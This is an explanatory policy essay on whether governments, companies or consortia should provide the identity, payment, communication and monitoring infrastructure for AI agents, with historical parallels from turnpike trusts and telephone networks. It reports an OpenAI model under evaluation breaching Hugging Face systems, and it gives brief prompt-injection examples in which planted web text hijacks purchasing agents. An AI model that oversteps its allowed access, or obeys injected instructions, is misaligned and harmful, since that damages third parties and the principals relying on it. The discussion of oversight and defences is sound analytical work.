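# Public, private and consortium provision of the infrastructure AI agents use

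## What agent infrastructure is and what it means to provide it

AI agent infrastructure is the set of shared systems and rules through which AI agents identify themselves, pay, exchange messages and are supervised. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as purchases or filings, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A seller must be able to tell whose agent placed an order, and a bank must know whether the account holder agreed to it. When something goes wrong, someone must be able to find out what happened and stop it. Governments, companies and consortia (bodies through which organisations, often competitors, jointly own or govern a shared resource) can each supply this infrastructure. The choice of provider affects who can use agents, who can switch them off and who is responsible for the damage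 they do.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed the concept of agent infrastructure in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define it as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. A protocol is a published set of rules that lets separately built systems exchange messages. In their account, an agent differs from a chatbot because it deals directly with the world as well as with its user, for instance by using an airline's booking site. It differs from ordinary software because it can follow a loose instruction, such as to reorder paper before the office runs out.

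The definition covers only what is external to the agent, whereas much research on safe agents tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues compare this with driver training. Agent infrastructure is more like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change the road and so do some good even where the training failed. Agent infrastructure often builds on cloud computing and the memory systems an agent needs to run, but the definition excludes them, so who should own the data centres is a separate question.

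They sort the infrastructure by three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or someone else. It includes linking an agent to a legal identity and certifying claims about it, such as which tools it can use. It also includes giving each running copy an identifier of its own, since two copies of the same model may serve different people and behave differently.
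- **Shaping interactions** takes in separate channels for agent traffic, points at which a person or a trusted program can step in, protocols for agents to communicate, and devices such as escrow that make a promise binding.
- **Detecting and remedying harm** takes in incident reports and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done.

These functions describe what the infrastructure is for, but its providers are easier to follow by layer, because different industries and public bodies already operate in different layers. The four layers are identity, payment, communication and monitoring. One layer can serve several functions. A payment system, for example, shapes an interaction when it refuses an order and remedies harm when it reverses a charge.

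### One purchase through four layers

Suppose a bakery with a dozen staff uses an agent to buy its packaging. The owner caps each order at 500 euros and otherwise lets the agent work unsupervised. When cake boxes run low, the agent looks for a supplier.

The bakery's agent starts by opening suppliers' websites, so it immediately relies on the communication layer, which consists of the protocols agents use to reach websites and one another, and the gatekeeping systems that admit some automated visitors and block others. Many suppliers leave gatekeeping to another company. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites. The agent's access to a price list may therefore depend on a firm with which the bakery has no dealings. That firm has little information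 about who is using the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that servers can identify the intermediaries through which agents arrive but not the user behind them.

In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) expects agents to check for themselves whether a seller is a real business and whether the bank account is the right one. He thinks they will be much less likely than people to accept a lookalike web address or a missing tax number.

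Next the agent uses the identity layer to prove whom it acts for. In Birch's account, the supplier has to find out which agent this is, whom it acts for, and whether that party really told it to place the order. The agent answers with a credential, a digitally signed statement about itself or its principal that others can check. The credential requires a registry, a maintained list that links agent identifiers to principals or operators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe one design, developed at an August 2026 meeting of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. The agent registers with a third party and receives an identifier that, like a licence plate, means little on its own. A counterparty can ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or query the registry for parts of an "agent profile", such as the principal's identity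 and the scope of what the agent may do. For a 300-euro order of cake boxes, the supplier would probably just confirm that the identifier exists.

None of this helps if the bakery does not exist. A credential that leads back to a shell company is, as Birch puts it, "a well-signed statement about nobody". A supplier may therefore want an official ID, which involves the state whether or not it runs anything else. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* gives a similar example, in which private contractors can build the protocol for presenting such an ID but only the government can supply the means of checking it, for instance a public key (published code that anyone can use to test a digital signature).

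The two sides then agree on terms. If the supplier also uses an agent, the two agents need compatible protocols to exchange offers, which are part of the communication layer. The identity layer also matters, because a link between the agent and the bakery could later serve as evidence that the agent made the contract on the bakery's behalf. If the bakery doubts that the boxes will arrive, an escrow service can hold the money until they do.

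Payment runs over a payment rail, the underlying system that moves and settles money, such as a card network or a bank transfer system. It also needs a mandate, a record of what the principal has authorised the agent to do, with its limits. The 500-euro cap shows why infrastructure outside the agent is useful. If the cap exists only in the agent's instructions, it is only as reliable as the agent. An attacker could plant text on a web page that makes the agent order 5,000 euros' worth of boxes (an attack known as prompt injection). If the payment system holds the mandate and rejects any order above the cap, that order fails even when the agent has been hijacked. Ten orders of 490 euros would still each pass, and preventing that requires a system that can track all of the agent's orders together.

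The monitoring layer handles this, with systems that record what agents do, flag trouble, and stop or reverse it. The purchase leaves entries in the logs of the bakery, the supplier and the payment company. To link those entries, an investigator needs an identifier common to all three. Chan and colleagues note that current access tokens each apply to a single service and cannot link an agent's activity across counterparties, or link the activity of sub-agents to the agent that created them. Some trouble also can't be detected by any one business alone. Chan imagines several companies whose inventory agents all come from the same developer. An attacker who places one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack all of the agents, and each company would see only its own odd order.

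Some layers depend more than others on adoption by other people, and this affects who can provide them. The bakery could benefit from an approval step or an undo function even if nobody else installed one, but it cannot by itself create an identifier that suppliers recognise. Chan and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss which infrastructure to build first, though they decline to rank the options.

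### How much agents already do

Purchases like the bakery's do happen, but the most often quoted figures exaggerate how common they are. Weiss and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that "agent traffic" had crossed a threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. That figure includes all automated visitors, even the crawlers that index pages for search engines. Among the crawler requests that Cloudflare could sort by purpose in June 2026, 52% were collecting training material for AI models.

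HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) counts agents separately from other AI-driven traffic. The company sells defences against bots, and its data cover only some of its customers. For those customers, traffic from agents and from browsers with built-in agents grew 7,851% in 2025 from a very low base, but still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. Over the year, about 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout pages. Multiplying the December share by the checkout share suggests that agents on checkout pages accounted for about 0.04% of AI-driven traffic at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because the checkout share is for the whole year, not just December.

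Consumer agents have spread quickly since then. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in August 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. The number of accounts doesn't measure purchases, but Birch, citing the same earnings call, reports that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase was more than $200. These figures suggest that companies and governments are settling who provides the infrastructure while agents' share of commerce is small and growing fast.

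### The five roles in provision

Providing a piece of infrastructure involves several jobs, and one body need not do them all. The registry in the bakery example requires five. Somebody writes the rules, such as what evidence a business must show to list an agent. Somebody builds the software. Somebody operates the registry, answering suppliers' queries and removing agents that misbehave. Somebody pays, through taxes, membership dues or a fee for each query. And somebody oversees the operator, with the power to inspect its work and to correct or replace it.

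The record of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, suggests that oversight should be treated as separate from operation. The company certified the privacy practices of websites, but Chan and colleagues recount that it often made no checks. They also cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get. Certifiers of agents could become similarly lax, so Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing them and requiring them to disclose how they work.

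Provision is purely public when government bodies hold all five roles, purely private when companies do, and purely consortium when a jointly governed body does. Few systems fit one of these categories completely, so it makes most sense to base a short label on who writes the rules and who operates the system, since those two roles decide most of what users experience, and to state separately who pays and who oversees. When different kinds of body write the rules and operate the system, the system is mixed, and a list of who holds each role matters more than the label.

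Trading halts on stock markets are mixed in this sense. Exchanges run the halts, stopping trading when prices move too violently. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the public regulator, standardised the procedure after the crash of 1987, as Chan notes in proposing similar "circuit breakers" for agents. Card payments are also mixed, because US federal law entitles consumers to dispute fraudulent charges and private banks void the transactions. The bakery's purchase would be mixed too, since it might combine a government's public key, a registry run by a company, a protocol from a standards body and whatever payment rail the supplier accepts.

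The owner of a system does not always govern it. An owner holds the system's assets, such as the servers, code and brand, and usually takes the profit or loss, while whoever governs the system decides what it may do and how its rules change. An exchange, for example, owns the machinery that halts trading but cannot decide alone to abolish the halts. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, which write many of the internet's technical standards, govern much equipment they do not own. Chan considers them well placed to standardise how agents communicate.

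The separation can also run the other way. A company may publish a protocol that anyone can use without charge but keep control over what goes into the next version. The protocol is common property for many purposes, but the company can still make design choices that favour some users over others. Chan and colleagues give the example of businesses that depend on advertising, which could prefer a protocol that makes it hard for one agent to block advertisements from another. Whether a protocol is under private control therefore depends on who can change it, which the terms of its licence may not show.

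### Five criteria for comparing arrangements

Chan argues that companies will build most agent infrastructure without government help, but doubts that they have enough reason to build it well. He assesses it on three properties: security, neutrality and interoperability. Security is how well the infrastructure withstands attackers who try to disable it, or to leak or alter what it carries. Neutrality is the extent to which it serves all agents on equal terms, whoever made them. A protocol that carries every agent's messages is still not neutral if it carries some of them faster. Interoperability is how well separately provided systems work together. It affects whether the bakery can keep its registration and its record with suppliers when it switches to another developer's agent.

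Two further criteria are oversight and accountability. Oversight is the ability of someone other than the operator to see what agents and their infrastructure are doing, and to intervene in time. It is easy to overestimate. A system that asks the bakery's owner to approve every order nominally has a human in charge, but Chan and colleagues point out that people ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complicated. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for harm, and that the injured party can reach them and obtain a remedy. Either can exist without the other. A regulator might watch every transaction even though a cheated supplier has nobody to sue. A supplier might also know whom to sue for a fraud that nobody was watching for.

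The criteria sometimes conflict. Accountability requires a link between the agent and its principal, but that link is also valuable to people who want to steal from or spy on the principal. Leaked activity records would show attackers which agents are worth attacking, and Chan and colleagues add that a loss of anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and put people in danger. The design that Hadfield and colleagues describe eases the conflict by allowing a neutral third party to hold the sensitive data and release them only under due process of law when an agent has caused harm. The protection then depends on how trustworthy the third party is. A government office would hold a list of who is behind each agent, which some businesses would not want a government to have. A company would hold the same list about its customers and perhaps its competitors. Members of a consortium would first have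 to agree on who may see the list.

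## Will companies build it without government?

Chan expects companies to build most agent infrastructure themselves because their customers will reward them for it. Users want agents they can control, and an agent is more useful if it can deal with websites and other agents, so companies have good reason to build infrastructure for both. But few customers will choose an agent because its wide use makes the whole economy a little safer, so he expects companies to build too little infrastructure for that purpose.

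The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Chan works, published the essay on 1 July 2025. OpenAI had released its first agent, Operator, only that January, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025). Chan therefore forecast from incentives, and cited Google's protocol for communication between agents as a sign that work on the infrastructure had begun. The seventeen months since publication offer some evidence on each step of the argument.

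### Controls over one's own agent

A control that a developer adds to its agent benefits the developer's own customers, who can pay for it. Markets usually supply such things well. Chan expects developers to offer narrow, revocable permissions, such as read-only access to files; sandboxes that preview an agent's actions; undo functions; and monitors that flag misread instructions.

Sellers have less incentive to offer a control that costs them money. Chan's examples are a default spending limit set too high and an undo function hidden for certain actions. Chan and colleagues find a precedent in social media, where the major companies have not let users turn down sensational content, an option that would make the product more usable but could reduce advertising revenue. A developer that earns a commission on purchases might be similarly slow to give the bakery a way to limit purchases or screen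 out advertisements.

Competition is only a partial answer. The bakery can switch to another agent, but it may not learn what the defaults are until something goes wrong. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Chan also warned that competing companies may release agents with too few safeguards. Competition probably improves controls that buyers can see, such as an approval button, more than it improves testing that they cannot see.

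Other controls work only if third parties accept them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the Agentic Economy* describes a digital wallet that lets a person prove their identity and authorise payments, but it is designed for that person to approve each transaction with a face scan. An agent shopping alone would need to prove something like "I may spend up to 50 euros on groceries this week", which the wallet can't express. A single developer can't solve this, because shops and payment companies would have to recognise the proof.

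Undo functions have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues point out that online merchants may resist reversals because they cannot predict demand if orders are reversed at unpredictable rates. Easy reversals also create moral hazard. When somebody else bears the cost of mistakes, developers have less reason to prevent them and users have less reason to watch their agents. The claim that demand produces controls is therefore strongest for controls that run inside the developer's own product at nobody else's expense.

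### Dealing with websites and other agents

Demand for this infrastructure comes from users, who want agents that can buy and book things, and from websites, which want useful visitors without a flood of spam. Chan expects companies that sell defences against bots to adapt their products, for instance by feeding suspicious agents irrelevant content, while websites make exceptions for agents they want. Even without a law, a review site such as Yelp might require proof of a real-world identity behind every review to protect its own business.

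Communication protocols also have a network effect, meaning each user benefits more as the number of other users grows. Ten agents that share a protocol can form 45 pairs. If another ten use an incompatible protocol, the two groups can form 90 pairs in total, but if all twenty use the same protocol, they can form 190. Companies can therefore gain a lot by agreeing on a protocol, even if no government tells them to. IBM's standard for communication between agents has now merged into Google's, according to *The Scaffolding Nobody Voted On*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a company in the agent business.

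Network effects also help decide whose protocol wins. Chan and colleagues note that Google introduced its protocol with several large enterprises, and that a smaller company could lose even if its design had better features. So although network effects are a good reason to expect a common protocol, it may not be the best one.

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose that a secure registry of agents costs 5 million euros a year to run, however many suppliers query it, and almost nothing for each extra query. Two registries sharing the same queries would cost 10 million. Customers would save money if one closed, but the other could then raise its fees. A natural monopoly comes from the cost of supply, whereas a network effect comes from what users gain by joining one another. A protocol can have a strong network effect and no owner,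 because anyone may be free to implement it. A registry needs an operator, so it is more likely to become a monopoly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes how private monopolies initially controlled the electrical grid and the telephone network, and how regulation later required them to serve customers without discrimination.

Private institutions supported trade before the regulatory state existed. Hadfield and Koh describe how merchants in the commercial revolution kept records of one another's conduct and formed clubs that could shut out cheats. They add that even market institutions such as credit rating agencies depend on legal identity, which states define. This fits Chan's one firm exception, the checking of official IDs.

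Events since July 2025 mostly support the prediction that companies would start building, but the infrastructure is incomplete. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that many protocols and standards were in development but at an early stage, and that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents was still missing. Chan could fairly reply that he set no deadline. He also lists inertia as a limitation of his analysis, because he assumes that companies respond more or less rationally to incentives and large platforms may be slow to do so. But without a deadline, slow progress can't count against the forecast, and agents will still act without the infrastructure until it is built.

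### Risks that no customer pays to reduce

Systemic risk is the risk of a failure that spreads across many organisations. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents might add to it because, when many firms use copies of the same agent, the copies can all make the same mistake at once, so the errors do not average out. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. A bakery choosing between two agents has little reason to pay more for the one that is less likely to contribute to such an event.

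Protection against systemic risk can be a public good, meaning that it is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (the supplier cannot keep out people who haven't paid). *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this idea to shared tests of AI systems. The organisation that creates a test pays for the expert evaluators and for checking that the test is sound, but everyone can rely on the results, so companies invest less than the tests are worth to society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about tools and data for verifying AI's work, which companies may keep to themselves as an advantage over competitors.

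A monitoring system that pooled data from five developers could catch attacks on their agents early. If it cost 10 million euros and saved each developer 4 million, it would be worth building, because the total saving would be 20 million. No developer would build it alone, because it would pay 10 million to save 4 million. If all five shared the cost equally, each would pay 2 million and come out 2 million ahead. But if the system protected every developer, including those that hadn't paid, a developer would do even better by not paying, provided that enough of the others did.

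| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer (€ million) | Net gain to each payer (€ million) | Gain to each developer that stays out (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |

Three developers could still sustain the system, because if one left, the other two would lose money by continuing and the system would close. But every developer would prefer to be one of the two that pay nothing, so they could wait a long time for each other to commit.

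A consortium can avoid this problem by sending its warnings only to members. A developer that stays out then saves nothing, so it has a clear reason to pay 2 million to save 4 million. Economists call a shared good that members can withhold from others a club good. Excluding non-members gets the system built, but it is wasteful, because warning one more company would cost almost nothing and a non-member's hijacked agents may go on to attack members.

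The consortium still ignores everyone else's losses, which are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Suppose the same attacks would also cost shops, suppliers and other outsiders 30 million. If the system costs 10 million, the developers would still build it, because it would save them 20 million between them. If it costs 25 million, they would refuse, even though it would save society 50 million. Better cooperation among the developers can't fix that. Someone has to account for the outsiders' losses, for example by making developers liable for them or by paying part of the bill from taxes.

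If one company had the business of all five developers, it would save the whole 20 million, so it would build the 10 million system alone. Hadfield and Koh think such concentration is possible, because agents generate data as they work and a firm can copy the resulting improvements to all its other agents. But with one developer, more of the economy would depend on copies of one agent, which is the condition that produces correlated errors. The company would also still leave outsiders' losses out of its decision about what to build.

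### What companies have pooled so far

Chan accepts that companies may provide some protection against systemic risk, especially if a disaster would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. His example is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes a voluntary arrangement for member firms to share information about flaws in models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and the Forum intended to try sharing with other AI companies. The agreement works as a club good, but a narrow one. It does not provide for the system Chan has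 in mind, which would combine anonymised records of agents' behaviour from many companies to find hints of a large failure.

The companies have since widened their cooperation out of self-interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by harvesting their outputs. US officials estimated that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The companies that pay for the sharing also bear these losses, so on the economic argument we should expect them to cooperate.

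In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's chief executive said the models had been undergoing an evaluation (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI chose how to run the test, but Hugging Face suffered part of the harm when it failed. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Undiscovered incidents are to be expected if companies monitor too little, though one case does not show how much monitoring they neglect.

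The industry has responded with plans. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed an exchange for information about threats involving agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Both support Chan's point about shared reputation, but neither shows that a proposal will become a working system.

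Even a successful club of developers would miss agents that run on models anyone can download, because no developer monitors what those copies do. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in June 2026, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm that adapted as it spread. Chan and colleagues suggest that people and agents who encounter such copies could file reports instead. Concern for their reputations can lead companies to cooperate, but Chan and colleagues note that it may also keep them from reporting damaging incidents, and that confidential reporting, as in aviation, could reduce this reluctance.

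Payments show the same division between what customers want and what they ignore. Hadfield and colleagues observe that the many new payment protocols for agents mainly standardise transactions and do not address the danger of a rogue agent accumulating a large amount of money. A shopper benefits directly from a standard way to pay, but not from a limit on how much money other agents can hold.

### Built, but how well?

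Chan is less confident that companies will build the infrastructure well. He grants that they may invest too little in security because it is expensive, brings no immediate return and can make a product harder to use. But he argues that Google, Microsoft and others stake much of their reputation on security, and that private companies championed HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between browsers and websites. Demand for security rises after a well-known failure, and faster processors have made encryption cheaper. He concludes that companies will include security features and improve them after incidents.

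That conclusion assumes that they can still change the infrastructure after an incident. Lock-in can prevent this, because users stay with a system that is too difficult or expensive to leave, even when a better one exists. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which the internet's networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and the protocol can't verify the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally sent out a route that brought the site down worldwide. A version of the protocol that allows verification exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because switching can mean losing traffic, and the benefits may arrive only after enough others have switched.

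Encryption probably spread more easily because a single website could adopt it and immediately protect its own visitors. A payment company's spending cap is similar, while identifiers and communication protocols are more like internet routing because they need wide adoption. Chan's expectation that problems will be fixed after an incident is therefore more convincing for spending caps than for identifiers, whose early flaws could last for decades.

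It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a company runs the infrastructure neutrally. Chan imagines bot defences that secretly exempt some agents, or websites that let favoured agents make more requests. Such favouritism could distort competition if the company also sells agents. In July 2025 he thought it too early to know whether this would happen, and recommended watching for it. But secret exemptions are hard to detect, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence of fair treatment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that payments between agents will end up on proprietary ledgers, which would let a few companies "steer and tax the entire agentic economy", unless open blockchain networks provide an alternative. Hadfield and colleagues, however, worry that cryptocurrencies would attract rogue agents because they have no identity layer, no oversight and no way to reverse a transaction.

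Network effects give a small company reason to connect its agents with everyone else's, but a dominant company may gain more by refusing, because customers who want to reach its large network must then join it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a developer could promote its own agents by limiting where its reputation system works, much as a restaurant cannot transfer its profile from Yelp to Google. The merger of IBM's and Google's protocols is encouraging, but it concerns communication, where nearly everyone gains from a common standard, whereas records and reputations are more valuable to a company that keeps them exclusive. The Decentralized Identity Foundation says centralised identity systems already stall when agents deal with services that have no identity provider in common, though it favours a decentralised alternative and so is not neutral.

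### Would government do better?

Government may not be able to fill the gaps that companies leave. Chan gives three reasons among the limitations of his analysis. Governments may lack the technical capacity to build the infrastructure, people may refuse to use it because they fear surveillance or censorship, and lobbying may make it less effective or less accessible.

These doubts apply more to some forms of public provision than to others. Weak technical capacity matters most when government builds or operates a system, and much less when it only pays for one. Fear of surveillance is most serious for registries and monitoring systems, which complicates the case for a public solution because companies have the least incentive to monitor for systemic risk. Lobbying can weaken written rules as easily as it can weaken a public system, and an industry with a few very large companies may be especially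 good at it.

The Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in both voluntary monitoring and compulsory reporting. California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation.

Chan concludes that only access to ID verification clearly requires government action, and that elsewhere governments should watch for problems and hold stronger measures in reserve. Whether this is wise depends largely on lock-in. If companies can replace a flawed system later, waiting does little harm and avoids writing a bad design into law. If the system is like internet routing, it may be very hard to change by the time its flaws are evident. Chan's essay mentions lock-in only as a motive for companies to limit interoperability,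 but the longer paper he wrote with colleagues treats it as a danger to infrastructure in general. The paper therefore gives a stronger reason for early action than the essay does, at least for systems whose value depends on wide adoption. Governments can start with mild measures such as convening companies, which Chan thinks could be worthwhile even if the companies would probably manage alone. Another mild measure is the programme on security and interoperability standards for agents that the US government launched in February 2026, according to TinyFish.

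His analysis also leaves out people with little digital access. A company that follows demand has little reason to serve a region where few people could use an agent, and making the infrastructure more secure or neutral elsewhere would not change that. Regulators of electricity and telephone companies addressed a similar problem with universal service obligations. *Photons = Tokens* lists these among the duties that regulators imposed on former private monopolies.

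## Roads and telephone networks as precedents

In seventeenth-century England, every parish had to maintain the roads that crossed it, even where most of the wear came from people passing through. Parishes had little reason to pay for good repairs that would mainly benefit outsiders. Developers of AI agents have a similar reason to neglect protection for people who aren't their customers. Parliament addressed the road problem by allowing local non-profit bodies, called turnpike trusts, to charge tolls. Private monopolies and states later ran telephone networks, and American carriers now vouch for callers through a system similar to what AI agents need.

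### How turnpike trusts paid for roads

A parish could demand up to six days of unpaid road work a year from its residents and, from 1692, could tax property income at up to 2.5%. These resources were not enough to maintain roads used by heavy wagons serving London. Bogart explains in *The Turnpike Roads of England and Wales* that local landowners and merchants petitioned Parliament for Acts that put stretches of road under named trustees. The first Act, in 1663, covered a short part of the Great North Road.

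The trustees borrowed by selling bonds secured on future tolls, so they could repair the road first and repay the lenders later. Most of the lenders lived nearby. Tolls varied with the type of vehicle, the number of horses and the width of the wheels, which roughly tied the charge to the damage done to the road. In 1834 tolls brought in £1.43 million, or 89% of the trusts' revenue.

Parliament fixed maximum tolls, barred trustees from taking profits and usually limited each Act to 21 years, after which the trust had to apply for another. It also granted toll exemptions, such as those in an Act of 1805 for soldiers, churchgoers, voters on election day and farmers carrying manure. Bogart regards such concessions as petty corruption, but doubts that so many Acts could have passed without them. Under this mixed arrangement, Parliament wrote the main rules and could refuse renewal, while local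 trustees ran the road and its users paid for it.

Bogart reports that trusts spent 10 to 20 times as much on roads as the parishes they replaced, fewer than 5% of which had levied a road tax in the five years before. By 1840 about 1,000 trusts managed 20,000 miles of road. Rosevear, Bogart and Shaw-Taylor (2024) report in *Government, trusts, and the making of better roads* that central government sponsored only 100 miles of new road in the early nineteenth century, while trusts made almost thirty times that length.

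Carrying goods between London and Leeds cost about half as much in 1838 as in 1692, although the price of inputs such as horse feed and wagoners' wages had risen by 75%. Not all of this fall can be credited to the trusts, since they tended to appear where traffic was already growing. When Bogart compared routes and controlled for the general trend, he attributed to trusts about half of the 40% fall in freight rates between 1750 and 1800. Average coach speeds, including overnight stops, rose from 2.6 to 6.2 miles per hour over the same period. Bogart (2004), in *Turnpike Trusts and the Transportation Revolution in 18th Century England*, estimated that all innovations in road transport saved more than 1% of national income in 1800.

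In a 2026 study of nearly 100 travellers' diaries, summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Fixing the roads*, more than half of the ordinary road mileage was poor, compared with less than a quarter of the turnpike mileage. Landowners gained too, though it is less clear how much. Bogart's overview compares parishes in eleven counties and finds that property income was 11% higher on average where there was a turnpike, though it was lower in three of the counties. *Turnpike trusts and property income* (Bogart, 2009) estimates a gain of at least 20%. Either figure would help explain why landowners promoted trusts and lent to them.

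Railways then took the traffic, often along the same routes. Many trusts still had debts, which Parliament was reluctant to cancel or pay. In the 1850s it warned trusts that it would not renew their Acts, but closures were slow. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary was still proposing in 1865 to let trusts lapse mainly where they had no debt. Most closures came in the 1870s. The *Local Government Act 1888* made county councils responsible for maintaining main roads.

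An expiry date on an operator's powers would be a useful protection against lock-in for agent infrastructure, because the operator would have to justify those powers to somebody who could withdraw them. When a turnpike trust lapsed, the next authority could still repair the road, but if an agent registry lapsed, the credentials that depended on it could stop working. An expiry date would therefore need a plan for transferring the registry's records. Roads were also easier to divide among providers. A thousand trusts could run one network because any wagon could use any road, whereas separately designed protocols may not work together at all.

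### American turnpikes that lost money

American states chartered companies with shareholders instead. Klein (1990), in *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods?*, found that their average dividends were barely above zero. Pennsylvania held as much as $2 million of turnpike stock and earned less than $5,000 a year from it, a return of a quarter of one percent. State legislatures controlled the tolls and usually required five or ten miles between gates, so much local traffic paid nothing. In New York, the legislature made these concessions in response to local protests, according to Klein and Majewski, in *Economy, Community, and Law*. Other travellers avoided the tolls by using "shunpikes", informal tracks around the gates.

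Klein argues that hope of direct profit had disappeared by 1805, yet companies built more than 500 turnpikes between then and 1838. The shareholders were mostly farmers, merchants and land speculators along the route. Their shares were in effect contributions towards a road that would raise the value of their land or bring them trade. Each could have waited for others to contribute, but Klein estimates that about 800 people stood to gain from a typical turnpike and at least 50 usually subscribed.

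This is evidence that companies may sometimes build agent infrastructure that loses money. A payment company might run an unprofitable registry because it expects additional purchases to more than cover the loss. The turnpike investors, however, lived close to the road and to one another, so they could see what they would gain and probably knew who had refused to subscribe. The businesses that a faulty agent might harm are scattered across many countries, and most don't know that they share a risk. Klein also notes that maintenance of the American roads often fell below the standard in their charters and that inspectors were lenient. Agent infrastructure needs continual maintenance too, and a company that built a registry for indirect benefits could lose interest in its security once those benefits had arrived.

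### Licence plates and driving licences

The state usually identifies the vehicles on a road, whoever builds it. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 required owners to register cars with a local council and display a number, and required drivers to hold a licence. Insurance became compulsory in 1930 and a driving test in 1935. Operators of private toll roads can use the same system by photographing plates and billing the registered keeper.

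License plates are a common comparison for agent identifiers, including the design by Hadfield and colleagues described earlier. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, an interview by Filan, Chan points out that identifiers can help even when an agent is badly behaved, because other agents can refuse to deal with it. He also likes that governments or companies could start with a bare identifier and attach the user's identity later if agents turned out to cause serious harm. But he thinks some additions would be hard to remove once developers had built them in. His example is a kill switch linked to each identifier, which a government might misuse.

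A car is a single object that police can stop at the roadside, whereas an operator can make a thousand copies of an agent in seconds or move it to a server abroad. A number plate identifies the vehicle's keeper, who may not have been driving, so British law requires the keeper to say who was. A registry of agents would need a similar rule if one operator ran agents for many principals. Driving tests are a weaker precedent. A person who passes one will probably drive much the same way next month, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so a certificate of competence would have to apply to a particular version.

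### AT&T and the British Post Office

In the early 1900s AT&T, the largest American telephone company, competed with thousands of independent ones. Rival networks in the same town often did not connect, so a shop might rent two telephones to reach all its customers. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, promoted "universal service", by which he mainly meant a single connected system under AT&T's control. The phrase later came to mean an affordable line for everyone.

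Under antitrust pressure, AT&T promised in the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913 to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independent companies use its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without the regulator's approval. The commitment improved interoperability but did not require AT&T to connect its local exchanges with a rival's in the same town. AT&T kept growing and became a regulated monopoly, which was widely justified as a natural monopoly. Regulators allowed high long-distance prices to help keep local service cheap, and by 1980 more than nine in ten American households had a telephone.

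AT&T also controlled what customers could attach to its lines. Its terms prohibited the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, struck down the prohibition and allowed customers to connect devices that did not harm the network. AT&T then required these devices to connect through its own protective connector, until the FCC replaced that requirement with published technical standards in the 1970s. After that, makers of answering machines and modems could sell directly to the public.

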